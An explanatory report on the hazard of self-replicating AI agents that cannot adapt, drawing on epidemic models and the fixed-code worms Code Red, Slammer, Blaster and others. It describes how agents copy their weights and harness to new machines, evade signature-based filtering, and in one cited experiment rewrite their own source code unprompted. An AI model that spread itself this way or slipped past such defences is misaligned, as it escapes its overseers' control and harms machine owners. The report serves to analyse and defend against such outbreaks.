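# The hazard of AI agents that can copy themselves but cannot adapt

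## What it means for a self-copying AI agent to be unable to adapt

A self-replicating AI agent is a program built around an AI model that installs working copies of itself on other computers, where the copies do the same. Researchers have built such agents and watched them spread across test machines. Nobody has yet documented an outbreak of the kind considered here, in which every copy is identical and none changes its behaviour when people try to stop it. Such an outbreak would resemble a computer worm, an older and better understood problem, which suggests that defenders should always beat it eventually. Whether that is right depends partly on what "identical" and "unable to adapt" mean for software that can reason about its surroundings.

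### Worms, agents and working copies

Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, define a worm as a program that spreads by itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. A virus, in their usage, infects files that would otherwise stay where they are, and it needs some action by a user before it can move on, so viruses tend to travel more slowly. Code Red, a worm of 2001, used a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software and compromised about 360,000 machines. Some ten million machines ran that software, which makes the catch look small, but Weaver and colleagues point to evidence that it was close to every publicly reachable machine with the flaw. Those machines were Code Red's vulnerable pool: the machines that a given replicator is able to infect at a given time. (A replicator is any program or agent that makes working copies of itself on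 further machines, where the copies do the same.)

An AI agent has more parts than a worm. Its core is a language model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Copying the weights copies the model, but the weights are only a file and do nothing until other software runs them. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report by ARC Evals (now called METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes an action, the program carries it out on a computer and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses its next action based on the longer prompt.

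That surrounding program is the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the word for every part of an agent that is fixed code or text rather than weights, including its standing instructions. Many scaffolds also give the model a memory, which may be just a log of past commands and their results. Finally, the agent needs a machine to run on. This constrains it more than it did Code Red, because a capable model needs a powerful graphics processor with a lot of memory. A household router could host an ordinary worm but currently could not host a large language model.

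To make a working replica, an agent must therefore transfer its prompts, weights and harness, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It must also start an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. They counted a replication as successful only once the new copy responded, and they tested separately whether that copy could produce another. An agent is a replicator only if its copies can also copy themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, define self-replication almost as strictly, as an agent deploying a complete and functional replica of its weights, code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. In one of their tests, though, the copying step was just a command telling the cluster's management software to run more instances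 of a service, so an agent could pass without being able to spread to a machine whose owner objects.

Some cases only partly fit the definition. A self-propagating prompt is text that makes AI applications pass it along to other AI applications, so only the text is copied, not the models. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers can copy its scaffold but not its weights, and the company can cut off every copy by closing an account. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm whose copies on small devices carried no model and sent their queries to infected machines that had one. Those partial copies let the worm spread to more machines, but they depend on the full copies. A replicator that carries its own weights is harder for defenders to stop, because no outside company can switch it off.

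### Where the pairing of replication and adaptation comes from

Kinniment and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of abilities. A system has ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn money, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that money, or anything else it controls, into extra computing power;
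- set up its weights and scaffold on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to a different one.

Replication covers the first two items and most of the third. Adaptation is the fourth, which the report elsewhere describes as adapting to "novel challenges" met in the wild. The phrase about self-improvement doesn't fit neatly under either. An agent could become more capable while nobody opposes it, and it could replace a failing tactic with a better one without ever becoming more capable. Only the change of tactics matters in a contest with defenders, so adaptation is best taken narrowly to mean changing tactics in response to obstacles or defenders, at any layer of the system.

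The report's definition requires all four abilities together, so it leaves open how to classify a system that can copy itself but cannot adapt. People still dispute whether copying alone should count as a danger threshold. The definition does not require that a system be able to escape from its developer, because weights can leak or be stolen. A replicator that cannot adapt would not need that ability either. It might begin with an agent acting on its own initiative or with a person who launches it on purpose.

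### Four layers at which a replicator could change

The first layer at which an agent could adapt is its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classifies the ways a language model could reproduce by what the offspring inherits and where variation comes from. Copying the weight file takes little compute and produces an identical offspring, so a lineage of such copies has no differences for selection to act on and cannot evolve in Darwin's sense. Other modes do produce variation. A parent might write a program that trains its offspring from scratch, or copy its weights and then train the copy further, but both take far more compute than copying a file. Hintze adds that selection tends to lower mutation rates, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and that a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its own rate to zero.

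Hintze's argument is only about inherited variation, and individuals in a population that cannot evolve may still be able to learn.

The second layer is the scaffold, which is ordinary program code, so an agent that can edit files can in principle edit the files it runs on. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, a worm running on an unchanged model rewrote part of its own source code without being told to, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026).

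Third, one copy could pass notes to the next. *EvoTest* (2025) describes a family of methods in which an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt, and the scaffold adds this reflection to the prompt for later attempts. The methods were meant for a single agent repeating the same task, but in a replicator the notes could travel with the copy, so the offspring would start with what its parent had learned. A dividing bacterium has no comparable way to record its experience for its offspring.

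The fourth layer is reasoning during a run. A model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, works as a temporary memory, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) treats its use as a form of adaptation that doesn't change the weights. Even the weak agents of 2023 adapted a little in this way. In one of Kinniment and colleagues' tests, an agent found that a command it wanted was missing from the machine and put together a substitute, though the substitute would have shut down the agent itself if its real scaffold had been running there. In another test, an agent got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong element of a sign-up page. Whatever a copy works out during a run disappears when the run ends, unless it goes into the notes or the code.

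*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides agent development differently, into model, memory, tools and workflow. Tools and workflow both belong to the scaffold. The paper does not list reasoning within a run separately, though this may be the most important way for a replicator under attack to adapt, because it requires no training, rewritten code or messages between copies.

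### The fixed replicator and the frozen-weight replicator

A fixed replicator has all four layers closed. Its copies are identical and its tactics never change, whatever defenders do. A frozen-weight replicator has only the first layer closed, so its weights stay the same but its copies can still choose new tactics while running. If weights were genes, biologists would call both populations clonal, meaning that their members are genetically identical or nearly so, but the term doesn't distinguish copies that can change tactics from copies that can't.

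Suppose a fixed replicator and a frozen-weight replicator each spread through a single flaw in a popular web service, and most owners install a repair overnight. Every copy of the fixed replicator keeps sending the same request, which repaired machines now refuse. Existing copies run until somebody removes them, but they can't create new ones on repaired machines. A copy of the frozen-weight replicator gets the same refusal, reads the error message, and looks for another weakness, perhaps a password that an administrator has used twice. If it leaves a note, the copies it makes start with that approach, even though their weights are unchanged.

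Many worms carry several methods of attack and try them in turn, which can look like adaptation from outside. Guan and colleagues still class these worms as fixed because the designer chose all the methods before release. That seems right, since a defender who captures one copy can in principle find every method it will ever try. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two identical copies in the same position may act differently. This variation is not a response to defenders, and a replicator that varied only in this way would still count as fixed, though defenders would have a wider range of behaviour to cover. A replicator does not count as fixed if its human author keeps sending it new methods, because the author is adapting it. Weaver and colleagues describe worms that could take updates from a central site. They also describe the Slapper worm, which somebody made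 by adding a new method of attack to the code of an earlier worm. Slapper is better thought of as a second replicator than as the first one learning.

A language-model agent with its fourth layer closed would be odd, because its scaffold would have to dictate every step or its model would have to be too weak to make use of a failure. Air and colleagues report that a chain of copies with the same weights and the same prompt got into three machines through three different flaws, so identical copies need not behave identically. The fixed replicator is a limiting case, useful for considering the danger from the number of copies separately from the danger from their cleverness.

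### The stationary target

The case for optimism is that defenders eventually defeat a fixed replicator because its copies are identical and its tactics never change. Defenders capture one copy and study it to find a signature, which is a fixed pattern in code, files, traffic or behaviour that identifies every copy, and a repair for the flaw it uses. Both work against all the copies and keep working over time. Each repaired machine leaves the vulnerable pool, which lowers the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes before someone cleans it. At a reproduction number of 2, a thousand infected machines infect two thousand more. At 0.5, they infect five hundred, which then infect 250, and the population shrinks.

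Guan and colleagues argue from history that worms have carried a finite set of methods, and that patching the flaws behind those methods has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. They also mention that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, although a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months. The argument implies that patching will eventually stop an agent that cannot adapt, but not how long that will take. It also assumes that defenders notice the outbreak, that a patch exists, and that owners install it faster than unpatched machines join the network.

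"Win" could mean containment, suppression or eradication. Containment stops further growth, though every existing copy may still be running. Suppression reduces the population until it does little harm. Eradication removes every running copy and leaves none that could restart the spread. Air and colleagues write that an agent which spreads autonomously "cannot be contained at a single point" and that every copy must be disabled. Disabling every copy is eradication, which is much harder than stopping growth. According to Guan and colleagues, patching has interrupted the spread. That is containment, and evidence for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others.

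Even if a replicator is sure to be suppressed eventually, the danger it poses can be large or small. Its hazard profile consists of how fast it grows, how large its population is at its peak, how much harm it does before suppression, and what remains afterwards. These can vary separately. Code Red took roughly twelve hours to infect the machines vulnerable to it, and Weaver and colleagues estimate that a faster way of finding targets would have cut this to less than fifteen minutes, with the same machines infected at the end. Harm depends on what the copies do as well as on their number. NotPetya, in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage by the estimate Guan and colleagues cite, while some earlier worms with no working payload disrupted networks merely through the traffic they generated. Copies of an AI agent could also do things that need some judgement, such as blackmail, which Kinniment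 and colleagues list among the "low-tech" threats that become serious at scale. A small enough outbreak might even do some good as a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that reveals a larger danger and may prompt action against it.

The stationary-target argument is least informative about what remains afterwards, which can be a problem even when the agent copies itself slowly. In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might within months be able to copy themselves between cheap household devices. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that such a worm would probably take days to make each copy, but would be hard to stamp out because it would have no central switch. The researchers called their estimate rough. They had based it on one type of gadget and one earlier network of hijacked devices, mostly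 off-brand television boxes, that had more than two million devices at its peak.

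## What epidemic models predict for a replicator that never changes

Whether a replicator that never changes eventually dies out depends on how fast it spreads to new machines, how fast owners patch and clean machines, and whether more vulnerable machines come online in the meantime. Epidemiologists have long had equations for this kind of process. In their simplest form, the equations assume that the tendency to spread is constant, which fits a fixed replicator better than most diseases because the replicator's behavior doesn't change.

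### The equations

Let N be the number of machines in the vulnerable pool when the outbreak starts. On any later day, S machines are still vulnerable and I machines are infected. Four rates determine what happens next:

- β, the infection rate, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in a day if the whole pool were still vulnerable.
- γ, the cleaning rate, is the share of infected machines that defenders clean each day. They patch each machine as they clean it, so the replicator can't return.
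- μ, the patching rate, is the share of vulnerable machines that owners patch each day before the replicator reaches them.
- Λ, the arrival rate, is the number of new vulnerable machines that appear each day, for example because somebody restores a machine from an old backup.

As the pool empties, more of the replicator's attempts land on machines that are already infected or patched, so each infected machine causes only βS/N new infections a day. Writing S′ and I′ for the daily changes in S and I gives:

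S′ = Λ − βSI/N − μS

I′ = βSI/N − γI

The second equation is the same as I′ = (βS/N − γ)I, so the infection grows as long as βS/N is larger than γ. A machine stays infected for 1/γ days on average, so the reproduction number is βS/(γN). At the start, S is almost equal to N, so the reproduction number is about β/γ.

Suppose that no new vulnerable machines arrive, so Λ = 0. The replicator can't reinfect a machine that defenders have cleaned, so they can't clean more machines than there were at the start. If the number of infected machines stayed above some positive level forever, defenders would eventually exceed that total. The infection therefore always dies out, however large β is and however slowly owners patch. The same argument limits the total time that copies spend running to at most N/γ machine-days. This limit is high because the infection may die out only after reaching every machine.

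When Λ is above 0, this argument fails. Without any infection, the number of vulnerable machines settles at Λ/μ, where patching balances arrivals. The reproduction number is then βΛ/(μNγ). If this is below 1, the infection dies out. If it is above 1, the replicator can persist indefinitely by infecting new arrivals, and the number of infected machines settles at Λ/γ − μN/β. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network research, mentions work by Hayashi and colleagues on a related case where the number of infected computers oscillates as new users join a network.

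The theorem that a fixed replicator always loses in the end applies to a closed pool. In an open pool, whether it loses depends on four numbers that nobody knows in advance.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a replicator doubles every three days and defenders clean 2 percent of infected machines a day, so γ = 0.02 and a copy survives for fifty days on average. Doubling every three days is a growth rate of about 0.231 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). The growth rate equals β − γ, so β is about 0.251. The reproduction number is then 0.251/0.02, or about 12.6.

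To make such an outbreak shrink, defenders have to bring the reproduction number below 1, which means leaving less than 1/12.6 of the pool vulnerable. About 92 percent of it must be immune. This share, 1 − γ/β, is the immunity threshold, and it falls quickly as cleaning speeds up:

| Cleaning rate γ (per day) | Average life of a copy | Reproduction number | Share of pool that must be immune |
|---|---|---|---|
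| 0.02 | 50 days | 12.6 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 1.3 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 0.84 | none |

The stationary-target argument relies on the case in the last row. With a signature, defenders clean 30 percent of infected machines a day, and the number of infected machines falls even though nobody has patched the uninfected ones. The rate of decline is only 0.3 − 0.251, or about 0.049 a day, so going from 10,000 infected machines to one takes about 188 days. In that time the replicator infects roughly another 51,000 machines, because each infected machine still causes 0.84 new infections on average before defenders clean it.

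The timing of patching matters as much as its speed. In a pool of a million machines with one initial infection, γ = 0.02 and no arrivals, the replicator eventually infects all but three or four machines if owners never patch. If they patch 2 percent of the vulnerable machines a day from the first day, the number infected peaks at about 7,500. If they patch at the same rate but start thirty days later, when only about a thousand machines are infected, the peak is about 270,000. The replicator is certain to die out in all three cases, but it infects about fifty times as many machines in total when owners never patch as when they patch from the first day.

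The replicator can persist if new vulnerable machines keep arriving. With the same pool and both γ and μ at 0.02, it persists if more than about 1,600 arrive a day, which is less than 0.2 percent of the original pool. At 2,000 arrivals a day, the infected population settles at around 20,000. Cleaning at 0.3 a day raises the arrivals needed for persistence to about 24,000 a day. This seems to be the model's strongest practical case for signatures, since they help whether or not new vulnerable machines keep arriving.

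### Thresholds, and viruses that lingered below them

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM adapted epidemic models to computer viruses, using a random network of machines with one-way links. In their full model, an infected machine may pass the virus to its neighbours, and it becomes vulnerable again once somebody finds and removes the virus. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that a virus inevitably dies out if people remove it faster than it spreads. A virus that spreads faster than people remove it may take hold, though it can still die out by chance while it is rare. In one of their simulations of 100 machines, the virus's spreading rate was five times its removal rate, and the number of infected machines rose to a plateau and stayed there. In another, the spreading rate was 10 percent below the removal rate, and the virus infected a few machines before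 dying out.

White and colleagues could compare this with data from six years of monitoring several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of viruses then known had turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), from the same line of research, attributes this partly to many viruses falling below the threshold. White and colleagues also observed that viruses took months or years to become common, which they attributed to how people shared software. Someone who swaps diskettes with the same few colleagues soon has nobody left to infect, so growth can be closer to linear than exponential.

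The computer viruses that did spread persisted for a long time at a very low level. The ordinary model predicts this only when the spreading rate is just above the threshold, which was unlikely to be true of all of them. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that the shape of the network was the cause. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links and a few hubs have an enormous number. Hubs catch the infection easily and pass it to many other machines, so it can survive on them even when it spreads too weakly to survive among typical machines. In their model the threshold is zero, so an infection can persist at any spreading rate, however low, if the network is large enough.

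They also find that at low spreading rates the infection persists but stays rare. If λ is the spreading rate along each link divided by the cleaning rate, and each new machine joins the network with three links, the share of machines infected in the long run is about 2e^(−1/(3λ)) when λ is small. That share is about 7 percent at λ = 0.1 and about a quarter of one percent at λ = 0.05. If every machine instead had about six links, the average in this network, the infection would die out at both values of λ.

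The zero threshold depends heavily on reinfection. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, like Kephart and White, assumed that a cleaned machine could catch the same virus again at once. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reports that the researcher Alun Lloyd objected to this assumption and added that the best-connected machines usually have the most sophisticated defences. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that the clustering of real networks, where a machine's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, also protects against spread. A fixed replicator that enters through a software flaw can't reinfect a patched machine, so the zero threshold should not be applied to it. But a replicator that enters through stolen or guessable passwords can reinfect a machine that has been wiped, because wiping doesn't change the password.

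Their data are worrying whichever model is right. They analysed reports on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, all fixed code for practical purposes, and found that strains had a characteristic lifetime of six to fourteen months. Anti-virus software that recognised a new strain was usually on sale within days or weeks, so the signature existed for most of the strain's lifetime, but many owners weren't using it. In the equations above, a signature makes a high γ possible, but a great many owners must each decide to use it before γ becomes high.

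### When defenders react to what they see

The cleaning and patching rates so far have been constants, but people patch more when they are frightened. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) accounts for this in its two-factor model. The first factor is human countermeasures. Owners patch uninfected machines at a rate proportional to the number of machines that have ever been infected, so patching spreads rather like an epidemic. The second factor is congestion, because the worm's traffic overloaded some routers and slowed its search for new machines to infect. The model makes β proportional to the cube of the uninfected share of the pool, so when half the pool is infected, the worm spreads at an eighth of its original rate.

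In Zou and colleagues' model, with a million machines and an initial reproduction number of 16, the number of infected machines peaks and then declines while many vulnerable machines remain. This matched what observers saw in the last few hours of Code Red's first day, when the number of scans fell before the worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed. Simpler models could not explain that fall. An earlier analysis by Staniford and colleagues had concluded that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC, but Zou and colleagues put the share at roughly 60 percent.

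The falling scans are good evidence that removal or congestion was already at work. The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence, because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to make the curves fit, and they say they cannot determine such parameters in advance for a new worm. Their broader conclusion that countermeasures will "eventually eliminate" worms also needs care, because their equations contain no arrivals, so the infection was bound to die out however people behaved.

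If owners patch in response to infections they hear about, a replicator that spreads slowly and breaks nothing will provoke little patching. The paper doesn't discuss this implication of its patching term. A fixed replicator can't adopt these traits on its own, but its designer can build them in.

### How much identical copies are worth to defenders

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how fast an automatic defence would have to be to hold back a worm like Code Red. They left out cleaning and patching because they assumed people need at least a day to organise them. They judged each defence by the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours and, to allow for bad luck, used the level that 95 percent of their simulated outbreaks stayed below. In the simulations, 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines,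 and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second.

Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines identified as infected. Content filtering blocks traffic that matches the worm's, whichever machine sends it. In the model, keeping the outbreak to 1 percent of the pool required the network to react within 20 minutes of each infection with blacklisting, but within two hours with content filtering.

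The 20 minutes follows from the reproduction number. At ten tries a second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable address. If the network cuts machines off sooner, each causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Blacklisting has to cut off every infected machine within that time, whereas a content filter needs only one captured copy to block all the rest.

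Moore and colleagues note that content filtering's advantage over blacklisting depends on the worm not changing as it spreads. If every copy looked different, defenders would need a new signature for each infected machine, and filtering would do no better than blacklisting. The difference between the two methods therefore roughly measures how much identical copies help defenders. Against Code Red, filtering gave defenders six times as long to react. Against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, defenders who wanted to keep infections to 10 percent had 18 minutes with filtering and 3 minutes with blacklisting.

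These figures assume that the filter is everywhere. When Moore and colleagues put filters only at the borders of three-quarters of customer networks, with a two-hour reaction time, a Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, since most traffic crosses a large provider. But even filters at the 100 largest could not keep infections below 18 percent for the faster worm, which made 100 tries a second, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread through the 0.3 percent of paths between networks that those providers did not cover.

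That last result assumes a worm with completely fixed tactics and defenders with a perfect signature. If the model ran for longer than a day, the worm would eventually infect every machine it could still reach, because nobody cleans infected machines. Filtering can contain an outbreak for a time by slowing it while people patch, but suppressing it requires γ and μ.

### What a little adaptation does to the forecast

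If a replicator changed its appearance in every copy, defenders could not detect all the copies with a single signature. Adaptation can help the replicator more, because one copy that finds a way around the defence may restart its growth. Biologists call the equivalent in nature evolutionary rescue, in which a variant that can cope with changed conditions appears in time to save a population from extinction.

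A short calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that defenders have turned the outbreak around, so that I₀ infected machines are declining at a rate |r| a day. Adding up the copies still running on each day of the decline gives a total of I₀/|r| copy-days. Let u be the chance, per copy-day, that a copy finds a way past the defence, passes it on to its own copies, and founds a population that grows. The expected number of such escapes is uI₀/|r|. If escapes are rare and independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

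1 − exp(−uI₀/|r|).

In the worked example, the number of machines starts at 10,000 and declines at a rate of 0.049 a day, for a total of about 204,000 copy-days. A fixed replicator has u = 0, so it has no chance of escape. The chance of escape is about 18 percent if u is one in a million and about 87 percent if u is one in 100,000.

At a rate of one in 100,000 copy-days, a single copy would need about 270 years, on average, to find a way out. Someone who watched a thousand copies for a day in a laboratory would almost certainly see nothing and might reasonably describe the agent as unable to adapt. But eventual suppression is guaranteed only if the agent cannot adapt at all, which no ordinary test could establish, and the guarantee does not cover an agent that is very bad at adapting.

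The formula also shows which defences help most against a replicator that might adapt a little. Doubling the cleaning rate to 0.6 a day cuts the copy-days by a factor of seven, which lowers the chance of escape from 87 to 25 percent at u = 1 in 100,000. Turning the outbreak around at 1,000 machines instead of 10,000, which means acting ten days earlier at this growth rate, lowers it from 87 to 18 percent. Patching without cleaning would fully contain a fixed replicator, but it works badly against one that adapts even slightly, because the copies left running can still produce an escape. If owners patched every uninfected machine overnight but cleaned infected ones at the old 2 percent a day, the existing copies would run for 500,000 copy-days, and an escape would be nearly certain.

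Independence is a questionable assumption for AI agents. Bacteria mutate separately, but copies of one model may reason about the same obstacle in much the same way, so either many get past it or none does. If u is equally likely to be zero or one in 50,000, its average is still one in 100,000, but the chance of escape is about 49 percent instead of 87. Correlation lowers the chance of escape here, though copies that do escape may do so in many places at once.

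The calculation also leaves out variants that existed before defenders acted. If copies already differ in ways that happen to affect detection, the signature may miss some of them from the day it appears, without their having to discover a way to evade it.

### Scarce hardware

All these models treat a machine as either vulnerable or not. An AI replicator that carries its own weights also needs hardware that can run the model, which shrinks the pool of machines it can infect and slows its search for them. Moore and colleagues calculate the infection rate, β, of a randomly searching worm by multiplying its number of tries by the share of addresses that are vulnerable, so if only one vulnerable machine in a hundred has a suitable processor, β is a hundred times smaller. A replicator could recover some of that speed by searching specifically for suitable machines.

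If we put their formula for β into the condition for an open pool, N cancels out. Whether the replicator persists therefore depends on how many suitable machines arrive each day and how quickly owners patch and clean them, not on the size of the original stock. A small pool limits the peak of an outbreak, but the outbreak may still continue if people keep connecting new, badly protected graphics processors.

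An AI agent also takes longer to copy than a worm. In the simulations by Moore and colleagues, a vulnerable machine becomes infectious the moment a worm's message reaches it. An agent's model weights may take up many gigabytes, and the inference server has to start before the new copy can do anything. The delay lowers the growth rate and gives defenders time to interrupt a transfer. The owner may also notice a running copy because it occupies an expensive processor that they probably want to use, and White and colleagues point out that a virus's removal rate depends partly on whether people notice it. Epidemic models fitted to worms of a few kilobytes would therefore overstate how fast such an agent spreads, perhaps by a great deal.

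Cleaning is also less regular than the equations suggest. A small number of companies own much of the suitable hardware, so one decision by a cloud provider could remove hundreds of copies at once. Other copies might be on machines whose owners are unreachable or uncooperative. If defenders never clean 1 percent of 10,000 copies, 100 keep running, and the count never falls to one as it does after 188 days in the model. A replicator that pays for its machines, as Kinniment and colleagues' definition of ARA allows, doesn't need a pool of vulnerable machines, so patching would have no effect on it. Its growth would depend on its income and on who was willing to rent to it.

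The worm that Guan and colleagues built also makes partial copies, which complicate the model. Each one adds to I but can't spread by itself, and a full copy can serve only a limited number of them. New infections would then depend more on the number of full copies than on I, and removing the few machines with full copies would stop many others.

Chance matters more when there are few suitable machines. Zou and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times with a million machines, and the runs never differed by more than 0.23 percent of the pool. They gave every early copy the same delay before its next attempt, which removes most of the early randomness. Moore and colleagues let each copy search at random. After four hours, the average outbreak had reached 55 percent of the pool, and one in twenty outbreaks had passed 80 percent. Under the simplest assumptions about chance, a replicator that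 starts as a single copy with a reproduction number of 12.6 has about an 8 percent chance of dying out early. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi model this early phase as a branching process, in which each infected machine infects a random number of others, and use the model to design an automatic defence that stops a worm while it is still small.

Suitable hosts may not stay scarce. The small models that Anthropic's researchers warned about in October 2026 would run on cheap household devices, which are numerous and which owners seldom patch or inspect. For such a replicator, γ and μ would be low and Λ would be high, a combination that lets even a fixed replicator persist.

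## How the fixed-code internet worms of 2001 to 2004 were contained

Seven large worms spread across the internet between July 2001 and May 2004, all running fixed code. Defenders quickly captured copies of each one, and every outbreak stopped growing. But some stopped growing before defenders had done anything that could have stopped them, so the seven are weaker evidence than they first seem that defenders will beat a replicator that can't change.

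The best measurements come from CAIDA, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, that monitored about one in every 256 internet addresses. Almost no machines used those addresses, so they received hardly any legitimate traffic. A worm that picked its targets at random sent about one packet in 256 to them, which let the group count infected machines worldwide.

### Code Red and Nimda

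Microsoft released a patch for the web-server flaw behind Code Red on June 26, 2001. The worm's first version appeared on July 12. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that it spread slowly because of a mistake in its code. Each copy chose its targets with a random-number generator, but the generators all started from the same values, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. A new copy mostly reached machines that earlier copies had already infected or that didn't have the flaw.

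On July 19 a second version appeared, identical except that its generator started from a different value on each machine. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. Its growth was already slowing by midnight UTC, when it stopped spreading and attacked the White House website, as its author had programmed it to do on the 20th of each month. The attack failed because the worm sent its traffic to a fixed numerical address and, as SpaceDaily reported, the webmaster moved the site to a different one.

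On August 1 the worm's built-in schedule allowed it to spread again, and it infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. Moore and colleagues think it infected fewer machines than before because owners had patched some between the two outbreaks.

Nimda followed in September 2001. It spread through email attachments, shared folders, infected web pages and flaws in web servers, and through back doors that an unrelated worm, Code Red II, had left on machines. Microsoft had patched the flaws months earlier. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) cites an estimate that Nimda infected more than two million machines, but the figure comes from a research firm's statement to a news agency and deserves little weight. Counting infected machines was hard even with good data. In two weeks of August 2001, CAIDA saw Code Red traffic from two million addresses but never from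 more than 143,000 in any ten minutes, a gap largely explained by home machines changing address.

No single measure could end Nimda. An owner who patched a web server could still catch it from a colleague's email.

### Slammer

Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003, and used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had patched the previous summer. The whole worm fitted into one packet, so each copy could send packets as fast as its network connection allowed, without waiting for a reply from each address as Code Red had to. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

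Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring. These mistakes protected few machines, because the copies together covered the whole internet.

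After about three minutes, the Slammer worm's growth slowed because its copies were competing for network capacity. Within an hour, many networks had blocked all messages to port 1434, the one Slammer used. (A port is a number that directs a message to a particular program on a machine.) This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues write that it "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

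### Blaster, Welchia, Witty and Sasser

Blaster appeared on August 11, 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The flaw was in a service that ran on ordinary Windows desktops, and estimates of the number of infected machines range from hundreds of thousands to many millions. Blaster also contained code to attack one of Microsoft's update addresses, but Microsoft avoided the attack by withdrawing the address.

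A week later somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. A contributor to the network operators' discussion *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm* mentions it as a new worm that supplanted an older one. Machines lost Blaster and became immune to it faster because of Welchia, but Welchia was also an outbreak, and its scanning for new targets overloaded many networks. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

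The Witty worm appeared on March 19, 2004, and attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, so its victims were people who had taken some care over security. The company had announced the flaw it exploited and released a patch only the day before. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly all of those with the flaw, and that it peaked after about 45 minutes. It then declined faster than any earlier worm, and half the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Filtering and cleaning contributed to the decline, but Shannon and Moore think the main cause was that Witty kept overwriting random parts of the hard disk until the machine crashed.

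Researchers disagree about how Witty started. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to find by chance, and concluded that the worm's author had used a list of targets or machines the author already controlled. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) argues from leftover data in the worm's packets that the infections spread in a very rapid chain through US military networks. Machines running the vulnerable software on those networks monitored traffic meant for other machines, so a packet sent to any monitored address could infect the monitoring machine. If Errata Security is right, a randomly searching worm can find some machines much more easily than their number suggests, and models that count one address per machine will underestimate the worm's early growth.

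Sasser appeared at the end of April 2004, two and a half weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. The university in San Diego was already blocking outside traffic to the port Sasser needed, but on May 1 Singh and colleagues detected the worm spreading between machines inside the network. It had presumably come in on a laptop or through a connection that the block didn't cover.

| Worm | Way in | Patch available before outbreak | Growth | Machines infected | What ended the growth |
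|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Microsoft web server | 23 days before the second version | doubled every 37 minutes | 359,000 | stop date in its code, with targets already running out |
| Nimda, September 2001 | web servers, email, shared folders, back doors | months | hours | perhaps 2 million | patching, mail filtering and cleaning |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Microsoft database software | six months | doubled every 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 | no vulnerable machines left |
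| Blaster, August 2003 | Windows desktop service | 26 days | hours to days | estimates from hundreds of thousands to many millions | patching, port filtering and cleaning |
| Welchia, August 2003 | mainly Blaster's flaw | about a month | days | no firm figure | patching and cleaning, then self-deletion |
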